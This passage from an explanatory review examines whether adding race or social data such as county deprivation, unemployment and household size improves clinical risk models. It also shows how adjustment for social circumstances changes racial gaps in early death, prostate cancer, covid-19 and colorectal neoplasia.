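Khor and colleagues describe two ideas of fairness that also conflict here. One requires the same care for patients with the same clinical characteristics, which favours leaving race out. The other calls for more care for a disadvantaged group so that its outcomes catch up, which can favour including race. In their data, including race would give more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients closer follow-up, but a White patient with the same tumour might then not receive it because of her race.

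### Race without a race column

Removing race from a model's inputs may leave much of the same information in the remaining inputs. *RIDDLE* (2017) describes a deep-learning system designed to fill in missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories, on the reasoning that race is correlated with income and access to care, which affect illness. Such patterns are less obvious in vital signs than in medical histories.

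Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to predict recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They used data from US intensive care units and matched patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, so that a model could not predict race from differences in these factors. Their main model distinguished 844 Black patients from 844 White patients with an AUC of 0.74. It distinguished Hispanic from Black patients equally well, and Hispanic from White patients less well, with an AUC of 0.67.

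Much of the information about race came from oxygen saturation. Intensive care staff can measure it with a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin, or directly in blood from an artery. A model using heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when arterial readings replaced the oximeter readings. The median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, but the arterial medians were almost the same, at 97.6% and 97.4%. This fits earlier evidence that skin colour affects oximeter readings, so part of what the model learned about race was probably measurement error.

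Two other possible sources mattered less. Blood pressure carried some racial information, but about the same amount whether staff measured it with an arm cuff or an arterial line. Measurement frequency gave an AUC of only 0.57, consistent with the small differences in monitoring that Shi and colleagues found at one hospital.

An AUC of 0.74 is far from perfect, and the models had been trained to predict race. A model trained to predict death or admission would use the same patterns only as far as they helped with that task. In the Boston experiment, both models received vital signs, including oxygen saturation, yet adding the race column still moved predictions by up to five points on average, which suggests that vital signs are an incomplete substitute for race. Developers can test their own inputs by training a second model to predict race from them, but they need recorded race to do it.

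## Experiments that add social data to clinical models

Some researchers have given models the missing social variables instead of adding or removing race. Most had only averages for the patient's county or zip code, while a few had data on each patient. In both cases, the models usually ranked patients about as well as before.

### County data for intensive care patients

In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care database, to three public collections of social data, one with 1,327 variables and two with about 160 each. They matched each patient's zip code to a county and gave the patient that county's values. Two of the collections also have figures for census tracts, which are much smaller, but they chose counties to make it harder to identify patients.

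The study covered 42,665 adults who had spent at least three days in hospital. The models predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and death within a year. The researchers compared 15 sets of inputs. Three contained only social data, each from a different collection. The other 12 used structured medical data, the text of discharge notes, or both, with either no social data or one of the three social collections.

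County data alone predicted poorly, with AUCs below 0.60 for all three outcomes. The next table shows the effect of adding the most helpful collection to the full medical record. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

| Outcome | AUC | Calibration error | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.03 | 9% → 4% | 61% → 47% |
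| Readmission | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 35% → 27% | 65% → 57% |
| Death within a year | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 20% → 20% | 74% → 74% |

The models with county data raised fewer false alarms for two outcomes but missed more true cases. About 6% of patients were readmitted, so for every 1,000 patients discharged, the models would raise about 75 fewer false alarms and miss five more readmissions. Raising the original model's threshold would have had nearly the same effect, assuming its scores follow bell curves. The county data therefore seem to have lowered the predictions without separating the patients any better.

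The improvement in calibration is also less impressive than it looks. A calibration error of 0.39 is very large when only 6% of patients return, since predicting 6% for everyone would bring the error close to zero. Ordinary recalibration would have helped far more than county data did. The researchers also tuned each model by a random search for the highest AUC, so two models could differ in calibration just because the search gave them different settings.

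Social data might still help patients whose circumstances are worse than average. Yang and colleagues trained separate models for diabetic patients and for four subgroups of these patients. They made 27 comparisons for each group, covering calibration error, false-positive rate and sensitivity across the three outcomes and three kinds of medical record. The table counts the statistically significant changes.

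| Diabetic patients | Number | Better with county data | Worse with county data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12,651 | 1 | 3 |
| Black | 1,710 | 7 | 7 |
| Over 75 | 4,520 | 5 | 1 |
| Female | 5,251 | 3 | 1 |
| Not English-speaking | 1,675 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 135 comparisons, 33 were significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. So the predictions did change, but 14 of the 33 changes were for the worse. The results for Black patients are especially hard to attribute to social information. When the model predicted death within a year from structured data, adding county data lowered the false-positive rate from 27% to 17% and sensitivity from 59% to 41%. When the model also had the discharge notes, adding county data raised the false-positive rate from 13% to 26% and sensitivity from 52% to 66%. The AUC fell slightly both times.

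One hospital's patients may live in counties too similar for county data to be useful. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the readmission test in All of Us, a national research programme, with 13,324 patients from more than 35 hospitals. The AUC was 0.60 with or without seven area variables, including poverty and median income. However, these variables were even coarser than county data, because the programme linked them to only the first three digits of the zip code. All of Us also asks participants directly about their circumstances, but fewer than 15% had completed that survey.

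### Checking errors by income, education and transport

Social data can also help audit a model that doesn't use them as inputs. Yang and colleagues found higher false-positive rates for readmission among older, Black and female patients. Rates were also higher in areas where incomes were low, many adults had not finished high school, or many workers commuted by public transport. An audit by race, sex and age alone would have missed the differences between areas.

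The income bands in this audit run from $10,446 to $250,001. That range is too wide for county medians, so the researchers probably used smaller areas here than the paper suggests.

Yang and colleagues suggest that poor access to care caused the differences, and that patients in areas with many transit commuters probably lack cars, but they tested neither idea. Around Boston, heavy use of public transport may only mean that an area is close to the centre. A group that is sicker on average can also have a higher false-positive rate, because more of its patients who never return still have risks above the threshold.

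An audit that finds no difference can be just as hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested audit methods on synthetic patients with built-in differences, so they knew the right answers. They point out that finding no difference may mean that there is no gap, that the audit examined the wrong variables, or that the group was too small. One of their checks is meant to detect whether a gap comes from proxy variables. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when the researchers gave it the wrong list of proxies, it recovered none of 48 cases, with no sign of the failure.

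### Why area averages describe patients badly

If Black and White residents of one county differ in income, the county's average income cannot account for any of the resulting difference in their health. It can account only for health differences between counties, which may be a small part of the total.

The invented disease from earlier shows how much information this loses. People with a low income had a 20% risk and everyone else had a 10% risk. Suppose half the patients come from a county where 30% of people have a low income, and half from a county where 50% do. A model that uses each patient's own income has an AUC of 0.60. A model that uses only the county's percentage of people with a low income predicts a 13% risk in the first county and 15% in the second, and its AUC is 0.52. A researcher could easily conclude from the second model that income hardly matters, although it is the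 only factor in the example that affects the disease.

In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual and area measures disagreed for 3,041 people in Olmsted County, Minnesota, as part of a project on predicting dementia. Their individual measure was based on features of each person's home, much like the measure Juhn and colleagues used for children with asthma. Their area measure was a deprivation index for census block groups, which usually contain several hundred to a few thousand people.

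Of the 652 people whose own housing indicated low status, only 12% lived in an area that was deprived by national standards, and 40% lived in one that was deprived by state standards. The cut-off explains part of the mismatch, because only 129 people in the study lived in nationally deprived areas and the overlap could not have exceeded 20%. The state cut-off put 774 people in deprived areas, enough to include everyone with low-status housing, but it still missed most of them, and county averages would presumably miss more.

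The audit's results also depended on how socioeconomic status was measured. With logistic regression, women from nationally deprived areas had a balanced error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.37 for other women. When Liu and colleagues classified the same women by housing, those with low-status housing had a slightly lower error rate than the rest, 0.36 compared with 0.38. Correcting a model for one measure could also worsen it for another. Giving people with low-status housing more weight in the training data roughly tripled one model's error gap between deprived and other areas. These estimates are uncertain because the test data included only about 40 people from nationally deprived areas, but they show that "low socioeconomic status" can refer to different people in different audits.

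Area data can also be out of date. A patient may have moved since giving an address, and researchers often apply one year's figures to a longer period.

### Individual facts about adults in Baltimore

Data on each person avoid the problem of averages. The HANDLS study recruited Black and White adults aged 30 to 64 in Baltimore between 2004 and 2009, and deliberately included poorer and better-off people of both races. This makes Black and White people in similar circumstances easier to compare than in most hospital data.

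In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) followed 1,998 HANDLS participants for ten years. They estimated heart risk with PREVENT, a race-free equation based on factors such as blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and kidney function. Poverty, education, home ownership and unemployment were all associated with cardiovascular death after adjustment for age and sex, but only unemployment was clearly associated with it after adjustment for the risk predicted by PREVENT. Unemployed participants died of cardiovascular disease at about 3.4 times the rate of employed participants with the same predicted risk (hazard ratio 3.39, confidence interval 1.80 to 6.40).

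Although unemployment was strongly associated with the outcome, adding it to PREVENT raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

| | Participants | Cardiovascular deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 776 | 40 | 5.2% |
| Employed | 1,171 | 13 | 1.1% |

A model that used only unemployment would have an AUC of about 0.68, so the variable contains a good deal of information. But PREVENT already captures some of it through predictors such as smoking, since 59% of unemployed participants smoked, compared with 40% of employed participants.

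The paper also reports a much larger number, a "net reclassification improvement" of 0.73, but this does not measure how much the predictions improved. It counts how often a new variable moves people's predicted risk in the right direction, regardless of how far. Unemployment has only two values here, so adding it raises the predicted risk of every unemployed person and lowers that of every employed person. Of the 53 people who died, 40 were unemployed and 13 were employed, which gives (40 − 13)/53, or 0.51. Of the 1,894 others, 1,158 were employed and 736 were unemployed, which gives (1,158 − 736)/1,894, or 0.22. The total of 0.73 therefore only restates the counts in the table.

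Unemployment may not have caused the deaths. Almost half of the unemployed participants, 378 of 776, said they were out of work because of disability or poor health. Unemployment may partly be a proxy for illnesses that PREVENT leaves out, in which case it adds missing information about comorbidities as much as missing social data. Downie and colleagues had too few deaths to analyze people who were too ill to work separately from people who couldn't find a job.

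The study included 55 cardiovascular deaths, two of them among people with no employment data. With so few deaths, it could easily have missed a useful improvement. It also excluded 1,496 people because their medical history or another predictor was missing. Of those excluded, 62% were Black and 43% were poor, compared with 56% and 39% of those kept. The excluded group's ten-year risk of cardiovascular death was 3.5%, compared with 2.75% for those kept, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The analysis may therefore have left out some of the people for whom social data matter most.

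Downie and colleagues could not test calibration, because PREVENT predicts non-fatal events as well as deaths and they had reliable data only on deaths. They could therefore have missed an improvement in calibration. They cite analyses of two other American cohorts in which social variables did not improve heart-risk equations. They also cite a 2024 study of several cohorts in which adding individual and area data to an older equation modestly improved discrimination and calibration for Black participants.

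### Heart failure

Adding social data to heart failure models once seemed to help one racial group in particular. Hospitals still estimate the risk of dying during an admission with an equation developed from about 40,000 patients admitted between 2005 and 2007. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) explains that this equation gives a Black patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient who is not Black.

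In *Machine Learning-Based Models Incorporating Social Determinants of Health vs Traditional Models* (2022), Segar, Hall and colleagues built new models from later admissions in the same registry and added zip-code data on income, education, poverty and unemployment. According to MDedge's *Adding social determinants of health to AI models boosts HF risk prediction*, the added data improved predictions for Black patients but not for others. The same year, Li and colleagues published *Improving Fairness in the Prediction of Heart Failure Length of Stay and Mortality*, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that social data can make predictions fairer for underserved patients.

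If adding social data improves a model's predictions only for Black patients, the improvement alone doesn't show why. Their neighbourhoods may vary more in deprivation, their medical records may be less complete, or their zip codes may indicate which hospital treated them.

More recent results are weaker. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 6,207 patients at University of Florida Health would die or return with heart failure within six months. They used a language-processing program to extract social facts about individual patients from doctors' notes, and added 968 county variables. They built separate models for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood, and with reduced ejection fraction, in which it pumps too weakly. The table gives the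 AUCs for logistic regression.

| Inputs | Preserved ejection fraction | Reduced ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Clinical and individual social data | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Clinical, individual and county data | 0.603 | 0.641 |

Individual data slightly lowered the AUC for one form of the disease and raised it for the other, and county data had the opposite effects. Yeh and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, but the test set for preserved ejection fraction contained only about 283 patients. At that size, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.6 is at least 0.06 in either direction, so none of these differences is strong evidence of a real effect. The county figures all came from 2019, although the patients entered hospital between 2016 and 2022.

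In both models, the patient's financial difficulties ranked among the three most important predictors by SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. This is consistent with the small changes in AUC, because SHAP describes how a trained model uses a variable, and a model trained without that variable might have predicted nearly as well from the other inputs.

Yeh and colleagues also found that among patients with preserved ejection fraction, the model missed a smaller share of Black patients than White patients. Among those with reduced ejection fraction, it missed a larger share of Hispanic patients than White patients. Standard correction methods narrowed both gaps, so these comparisons don't show that social data made the models fairer.

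Studies also disagree about what counts as social data. *Explainable mortality prediction models incorporating social health determinants and physical frailty* (2025) gives as examples a patient's primary language and type of insurance, which hospitals record for administrative reasons. Kumar and Rose cite a 2023 review of social factors and heart failure in which even the direction of the effects varied widely between studies.

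### A risk score made from social facts

A polysocial risk score combines many social facts into one number. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a score designed for people with type 2 diabetes to 17,857 adults in primary care at University of Florida Health. The score used age, sex, race and ten social or behavioural variables, but no diagnoses or test results. It estimated each patient's risk of being hospitalized within a year. During that year, 4.2% of the patients were hospitalized.

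The original score had an AUC of about 0.40 in the new patients, so it tended to rank those who went to hospital below those who didn't. After the researchers retrained it on 70% of the new data, the AUC rose to 0.671. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 15.1% entered hospital, compared with 0.9% of the tenth with the lowest scores.

Social facts may account for little of this success. Smoking and alcohol use were unknown for more than 99% of the patients, and drug use was unknown for all of them. Insurance was "no pay" for 99.9%, and employment was "other" for 95%. Age was the most influential predictor, and the paper does not report how well age alone would have performed.

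Food insecurity was also among the most influential variables, although no patient was recorded as food insecure. The variable only separated patients described as "nourished/well-develop" (96.3%) from those whose status was unknown. That wording resembles a standard physical examination phrase more than an answer about affording food. The model may have learned something about how clinicians complete records, as with the measurement counts in intensive care.

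Gou and colleagues describe the version of their model with the highest AUC as also having the most balanced errors. Its errors were balanced because it missed almost everyone who entered hospital, with a false-negative rate of 99.8% for both Black and White patients. When they trained the model on equal numbers of patients who did and didn't enter hospital, it missed 38% of Black, 39% of White and 54% of Hispanic patients who did. This version is more useful, and its results show a gap between Hispanic patients and the other two groups that wasn't visible in the first version.

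Kumar and Rose found a similar failure when they applied the older heart-failure equation to Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. It identified none of the deaths in any racial group, although its AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. Only about 5% of the patients died, so a threshold chosen for overall accuracy can flag nobody. A model that scores as fairer or more accurate may therefore not help patients unless its threshold suits the decision it is used for.

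### Causes that add nothing to a prediction

Downie and colleagues mention the common explanation that social data have a small effect because social conditions act "upstream" of the medical risk factors already in the model. Another invented example shows how these risk factors could carry the whole effect of poverty. Suppose half of poor people have high blood pressure, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that high blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack from 5% to 25%, and that poverty affects this risk only through blood pressure. The risk is then 15% for poor people and 9% for everyone else.

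Adding income to a model that includes blood pressure will not improve its predictions or raise its AUC, because two people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a heart attack, whatever they earn. But poverty is responsible for two-fifths of poor people's heart attacks. Their risk would fall from 15% to 9% if they had high blood pressure only as often as everyone else.

This explanation is especially plausible in intensive care. Poverty may affect who becomes critically ill, but once a patient has arrived, laboratory results and severity scores describe most of the immediate danger, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The explanation applies less well to readmission, which also depends on whether a patient can pay for medicine, get to an appointment or find help at home. The weakness of county averages is a more likely reason that adding social data did not improve readmission predictions.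 Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies with individual social data generally reported better predictions, often for a specific outcome such as HIV risk or attempted suicide.

How much a variable improves a prediction depends on the information it adds to the other inputs, not on how unequally the groups are exposed to it. The gene from the earlier example could greatly improve a model without explaining any of the racial gap, because it is equally common in both groups.

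The opposite can also happen. In the blood pressure example, suppose that 20% of group A and 60% of group B are poor. Their risks will be 10.2% and 12.6%, and poverty accounts for the entire gap. But once a model includes blood pressure, neither income nor group membership will improve it, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would not see the gap or its cause.

In the Baltimore study, 37 of 1,122 Black participants (3.3%) and 18 of 876 White participants (2.1%) died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Adding unemployment to the model raised the AUC by 0.02 for Black participants and 0.04 for White participants, but this does not explain why the death rates differed. To find out whether unemployment contributed, a researcher would have to know how common it was in each group and compare the death rates of Black and White participants with the same employment status.

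## Group differences re-examined in fuller datasets

Comparing the death rates of Black and White people in the same circumstances requires a large study with data on those circumstances for every participant. In *Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA*, Bundy, Mills and colleagues (2023) followed 48,170 people aged 20 to 74 who had answered a US government survey called NHANES between 1999 and 2018. Of these, 3,194 died before the age of 75.

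### A gap that vanishes: early death in the United States

Among people of the same age and gender, Black adults died before 75 at 1.59 times the rate of White adults (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 1.76). Also adjusting for employment, family income, food security, education, a regular place to get health care, health insurance, home ownership and living with a partner reduced this ratio of death rates, called a hazard ratio, to 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10).

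They also counted how many of these eight circumstances were unfavourable for each person.

| Unfavourable circumstances | Death rate relative to none | Share of Black adults | Share of White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 1.93 | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 14.2% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 3.98 | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 4.78 | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 15.4% | 6.1% |
| 6 or more | 7.82 | 15.6% | 4.0% |

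Weighting the death rates by these shares gives an average of 4.3 for Black adults and 2.7 for White adults, a ratio of 1.56. The calculation is rough because it ignores age, but it suggests that the unequal distribution of these circumstances could produce nearly the whole gap. In the researchers' own breakdown, low income accounted for 24% of the gap, lack of private insurance for 19%, living without a partner for 18% and unemployment for 16%.

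Bundy and colleagues treat all eight variables as mediators. "Explained by" then means that Black and White adults would die at the same rate if their circumstances at the time of the survey were the same, provided that those circumstances cause the deaths. This is doubtful for some of the variables. A fifth of participants counted as unemployed, far above the official unemployment rate, even though the survey grouped students and retired people with the employed. The category therefore probably includes many people who were too ill to work, as it did in Baltimore. Adjusting for unemployment would then remove some differences in illness that unemployment did not cause. The insurance variable, which compares private insurance with government insurance or none, has a similar problem, because Bundy and colleagues think government insurance is unlikely to raise anyone's risk of death.

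Other errors work in the opposite direction. The main analysis split family income at three times the poverty line, which leaves residual confounding if Black families below that line are poorer than White families below it. The survey also lacked usable data on wealth, discrimination and childhood conditions. The ratio of exactly 1.00 may therefore partly reflect errors that cancel out. Two earlier analyses, which used an older round of the survey and fewer social variables, explained only part of the gap. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a separate study of heart disease in several ethnic groups, adjusting for socioeconomic status also reduced the Black-White gap in mortality but did not eliminate it.

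Richer data can also widen a gap. Hispanic adults died early at 0.84 times the rate of White adults before adjustment for social factors and at 0.50 times the rate after it. They had lower incomes, less schooling and less private insurance, so the unadjusted figure understated their survival advantage over White adults in similar circumstances. Bundy and colleagues suggest that unmeasured social behaviours and cultural values may protect them. Missing deaths could also contribute, because the death index covers only the United States and its territories, so a participant who died after moving abroad would count as alive.

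### A gap that reverses: deaths from prostate cancer

*Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Vince, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 US studies that compared the survival of Black and White men with prostate cancer. The studies covered about 1.02 million patients and were published before June 2020. The researchers gave each study up to 20 points for how well it accounted for social and related differences, then calculated the average hazard ratio at each level. A ratio above 1 means Black patients died at a higher rate.

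| Score | Death from prostate cancer | Studies | Death from any cause | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 5) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) | 5 | 1.17 (1.02 to 1.34) | 5 |
| Intermediate (5 to 9) | 1.09 (1.01 to 1.18) | 15 | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.09) | 16 |
| High (10 or more) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | 5 | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.04) | 15 |

Across all 25 studies of death from prostate cancer, the average ratio is 1.08 (0.99 to 1.19), but this average hides opposite results at the two ends of the scale.

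The scoring method makes the reversal harder to interpret. Vince and colleagues gave studies 5 points for standardized treatment and 4 for equal insurance benefits, but only 2 each for adjusting for income and insurance status. Adjusting for cancer severity earned up to 3 points, comorbidity 2, and age and region 1 each. Adjusting for education or employment earned no points. A clinical trial that treated everyone alike and adjusted for severity, comorbidity and age would score 11, a high score, without any data on patients' social circumstances. Only 15 of the 47 studies adjusted for income and only six for insurance status. The results in the high-scoring group probably reflect similar care for Black and White men more than adjustment for poverty.

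The three groups of studies also included different men. People who join a trial may be healthier or better informed than other patients, and this selection may differ by race. Some patients may appear in more than one study, and each end of the scale has only five studies of death from prostate cancer. The researchers also fitted a line to the results, which starts at a hazard ratio of 1.42 for a score of zero, falls by about 4% with each extra point, and crosses 1 at about 8.6 points. Extending the line to the full 20 points would give a ratio of 0.63, but this does not show what would happen under perfect social equality, because the line describes differences between studies that vary in many ways.

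*Individual income and race-associated differences in prostate cancer mortality* avoids this problem by making its comparison within one set of patients, drawn from a statewide cancer registry. Black men were more likely than White men to die of prostate cancer after adjustment for clinical characteristics alone, but not after further adjustment for regional and individual social data. This supports the idea that social conditions contribute to the gap, although here the gap disappeared instead of reversing.

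Treatment and insurance are mediators in these studies because a Black man's race can affect which care he gets, and the care affects whether he survives. Saying they "explain" the gap means that Black men with prostate cancer who receive the same care as White men die of it no more often. It does not mean that Black men receive the same care or are equally likely to get the cancer.

### Equal access to care

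The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, comes close to testing what equal care would do. It charges no insurance premiums and little or nothing for treatment, and it helps patients with transport and housing. *Equity and Cancer Survival Among Veterans Health Administration Patients* (Bullard, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 studies, 20 of them on prostate cancer. Black veterans with prostate cancer died of it at 0.90 times the rate of other veterans (0.85 to 0.96). Across all the cancers studied, Black veterans died from any cause at 0.93 times the rate of other veterans.

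These results suggest that access to care matters, but VHA patients are not typical. The armed forces select recruits partly for their health, so Black veterans who use the VHA may be healthier than other Black Americans. Bullard and colleagues discuss this possibility as a "healthy Black veteran effect". They also warn of collider bias, which can arise when two things both affect who enters a study. Suppose Black veterans of all incomes use the VHA, but White veterans with good jobs mostly use private insurance, so the White men left in the VHA are poorer and sicker. Black patients in the VHA would then do well relative to White patients even if its care were no more equal than care elsewhere.

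*Neighborhood Deprivation, Race and Ethnicity, and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Wadhwa, Roscoe and colleagues, 2024) reduced one source of difference by comparing men from the same California neighbourhoods. The study included 1,881 prostate cancer patients in the veterans' system in Los Angeles and 47,580 men who lived in census tracts with at least one veteran but received care elsewhere.

| Black-White hazard ratio | Veterans' system | Other care |
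|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.90 (0.76 to 1.06) | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.24) |
| Death from prostate cancer | 1.13 (0.71 to 1.80) | 1.15 (1.05 to 1.25) |

The racial gap in deaths from any cause was clearly smaller in the veterans' system (p = 0.01). The ratios for death from prostate cancer were almost identical in the two systems, but only 113 of the veterans died of the disease, so the study could have missed a large difference. Both sets of ratios are adjusted for neighbourhood status using an index that includes the percentages of Black and White residents, which removes some of the racial difference the study set out to measure.

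### A gap that persists: who gets prostate cancer

Survival studies start with men who already have cancer, so they cannot detect a difference in how many men develop it. Stock, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Prostate Cancer Epidemiology Across Disease States*, followed more than 6.5 million male veterans who used the VHA. Over the study years, Black veterans developed localized prostate cancer at 2.1 to 2.5 times the rate of White veterans of the same age. For more advanced forms, the rate was 2.3 to 4.1 times as high.

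The racial difference after diagnosis depended on the cancer's stage. Black veterans were more likely to develop metastases if their cancer had not spread and still responded to hormone treatment (hazard ratio 1.36), but less likely to die if it had spread and no longer responded (0.84). *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prostate Cancer Outcomes*, a study of 7.8 million patients in the same health system, found that Black veterans had nearly twice the burden of metastatic disease even though they responded to treatment as well as White veterans.

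A higher number of cases can outweigh better survival. If Black veterans get prostate cancer twice as often as White veterans and die of it at 0.9 times the rate once they have it, the disease will kill roughly 1.8 times as large a share of them. This helps reconcile the survival studies with *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mortality Across the Veterans Health Administration*, which counted deaths among all patients, including those without cancer. Black men in the VHA still died of cancer more often than White men, although the gap was smaller than in the general population.

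A gap that persists under equal access isn't necessarily biological. Veterans grew up, worked and often received medical care elsewhere before they joined the VHA, and equal access now cannot undo earlier differences. More frequent testing in one group can also raise the number of early cancers found, though it would not explain an excess of advanced ones. Still, social factors would have to explain more here than they did for early death. By the earlier E-value calculation, a single missing variable would have to be about 3.4 times as common among Black veterans and multiply the risk by 3.4 to produce even a twofold gap. Few social variables are that unequal. Several together might be enough, and inherited risk may also contribute, but these data don't show how much.

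### Gaps that shrink: covid-19 in England

*Ethnic differences in SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Mathur, Rentsch and colleagues, 2021) used OpenSAFELY, a research platform that holds the general practice records of about 40% of people in England. The study covered 17.3 million adults, excluding care home residents, and added variables to its model in stages. The table gives hazard ratios for death from covid-19 from February to early August 2020, compared with White adults.

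| Variables in the model | South Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity only | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Age and sex added | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| Area deprivation added | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| Illnesses, clinical measurements and GP visits added | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Household size added | 1.26 (1.15 to 1.37) | 1.51 (1.33 to 1.71) |

Before adjustment, South Asian and Black adults appeared slightly safer than White adults because they were about eight years younger on average, and covid-19 is much more dangerous to older people. Age is a confounder here because it distorts the comparison but is not a way in which disadvantage harms health. Adjusting for age revealed that South Asian and Black adults were at higher risk.

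The variables in the last three rows are better understood as mediators. Discrimination and low pay can lead people to live in deprived areas and crowded homes, and can contribute to illnesses such as diabetes. Adjusting for these variables together reduced the excess risk from 85% to 26% for South Asian adults and from 88% to 51% for Black adults. Household size mattered much more for South Asian adults, about a quarter of whom lived in households of six or more people, compared with 5% of White adults. The share that each variable "explains" depends partly on the order in which the researchers added them, because deprivation, illness and household size are correlated. If they had added household size first, for example, it might have accounted for some of the excess risk that was attributed to deprivation.

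Some of the remaining gap could be residual confounding, since the deprivation measure describes areas rather than individuals and the records lacked data on occupation and experiences of discrimination. But the comparison may understate how exceptional covid-19 was, because after the same adjustments, South Asian and Black adults were 15% less likely than White adults to die of other causes. *Risk factors for excess all-cause mortality during the first wave* cites an analysis that compared covid-19 deaths with other deaths and found odds ratios above 2 for the minority groups.

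In the second wave, from September to December 2020, the hazard ratio for death with the same variables in the model fell to 0.92 for Black adults (0.73 to 1.16) and rose to 1.87 for South Asian adults (1.68 to 2.07). A fixed biological difference could hardly explain a higher risk in spring that was gone by autumn. For Black adults, a change in exposure to the virus is a more likely reason, because their hazard ratio for a positive test also fell, from 1.69 to 0.85. Exposure explains the change less completely for South Asian adults, whose hazard ratio for a positive test fell while the ratio for death rose. Limited testing in the first wave makes these comparisons uncertain.

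The stage at which a study starts including people also affects which gaps it can find. In the first wave in England, minority groups' excess risk of testing positive was about as large as their excess risk of death, which suggests that much of the gap in deaths arose because they were more likely to catch the virus. A study of only hospital patients leaves out this difference in infection risk. Mathur and colleagues say their results resemble those of US studies, although Yehia and colleagues found no association between race and death.

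### Colorectal growths and neighbourhood

Richer data can improve predictions within a racial group without explaining the gap between groups. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, studied 2,393 people who had screening colonoscopies in and around Cleveland, Ohio. Doctors found advanced neoplasia (cancer or a growth especially likely to become cancer) in 8.4% of African Americans and 6.3% of European Americans, an odds ratio of about 1.4. The odds ratio fell to 1.08 (0.75 to 1.54) in a model that included age, sex, weight, smoking, diabetes, family history and calcium use, before the researchers considered neighbourhoods. Several of these variables are probably mediators, including diabetes, which affected 25% of African Americans and 9% of European Americans.

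They also built a separate model for each group, using a selection procedure to choose the predictors. It selected six for European Americans and four for African Americans, and only age and years of smoking were in both lists. Family history was a predictor only for European Americans, and diabetes only for African Americans. These differences may be real, but with just 92 cases in one group and 79 in the other, a selection procedure can easily choose different predictors by chance.

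The researchers then added a deprivation index for each person's census tract. A ten-point rise on its 100-point scale multiplied the odds of advanced neoplasia by 1.24 among European Americans (1.03 to 1.50) and by 1.07 among African Americans (0.89 to 1.28). Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that deprivation was a significant predictor in the first group but not in the second, but this doesn't show that the association differs between the groups. Comparing the two estimates directly gives a p-value of about 0.27, so chance could easily account for the difference.

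Without the index, the model for European Americans overestimated risk in the least deprived neighbourhoods and underestimated it in the most deprived. Adding the index corrected most of this error and raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.700, although the researchers tested the model on the same people they used to build it. Neighbourhood could mediate the racial gap, because segregation affects where people live. But the index was not a significant predictor when the researchers analysed both groups together, so the study provides little evidence that deprivation explains the gap.

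### The dispute over adjusting away inequality

Critics object that adjustment can remove an inequality from the results while people continue to suffer from it. In the NHANES study, the age- and gender-standardized rate of early death was 852 per 100,000 Black adults per year and 546 per 100,000 White adults. That difference of 306 deaths per 100,000 per year exists even though the adjusted hazard ratio was 1.00. Katikireddi and colleagues raised a similar objection to the adjustments in the US covid-19 study.

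Adjustment can also hide discrimination by doctors. Suppose doctors take longer to refer Black men with symptoms of prostate cancer, so the men's tumours are more advanced when treatment starts. A study that adjusts for the extent of the disease will compare these men with White men whose tumours are equally advanced. It may find no difference in survival, even though some of the Black men died because of the delay. Of the 47 studies in the prostate cancer meta-analysis, 41 adjusted for the extent of the disease.

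Defenders of adjustment can reply that an unadjusted gap is also easy to misread, because readers may assume the cause is biological. Vince and colleagues cite their earlier finding that fewer than 5% of prostate cancer studies acknowledged racism or social conditions as possible confounders, and that studies often implied race itself caused the worse outcomes. A gap that shrinks when men receive similar care is evidence against that interpretation. It also suggests what a government or hospital could change, which is the appeal of VanderWeele and Robinson's reading of race coefficients.

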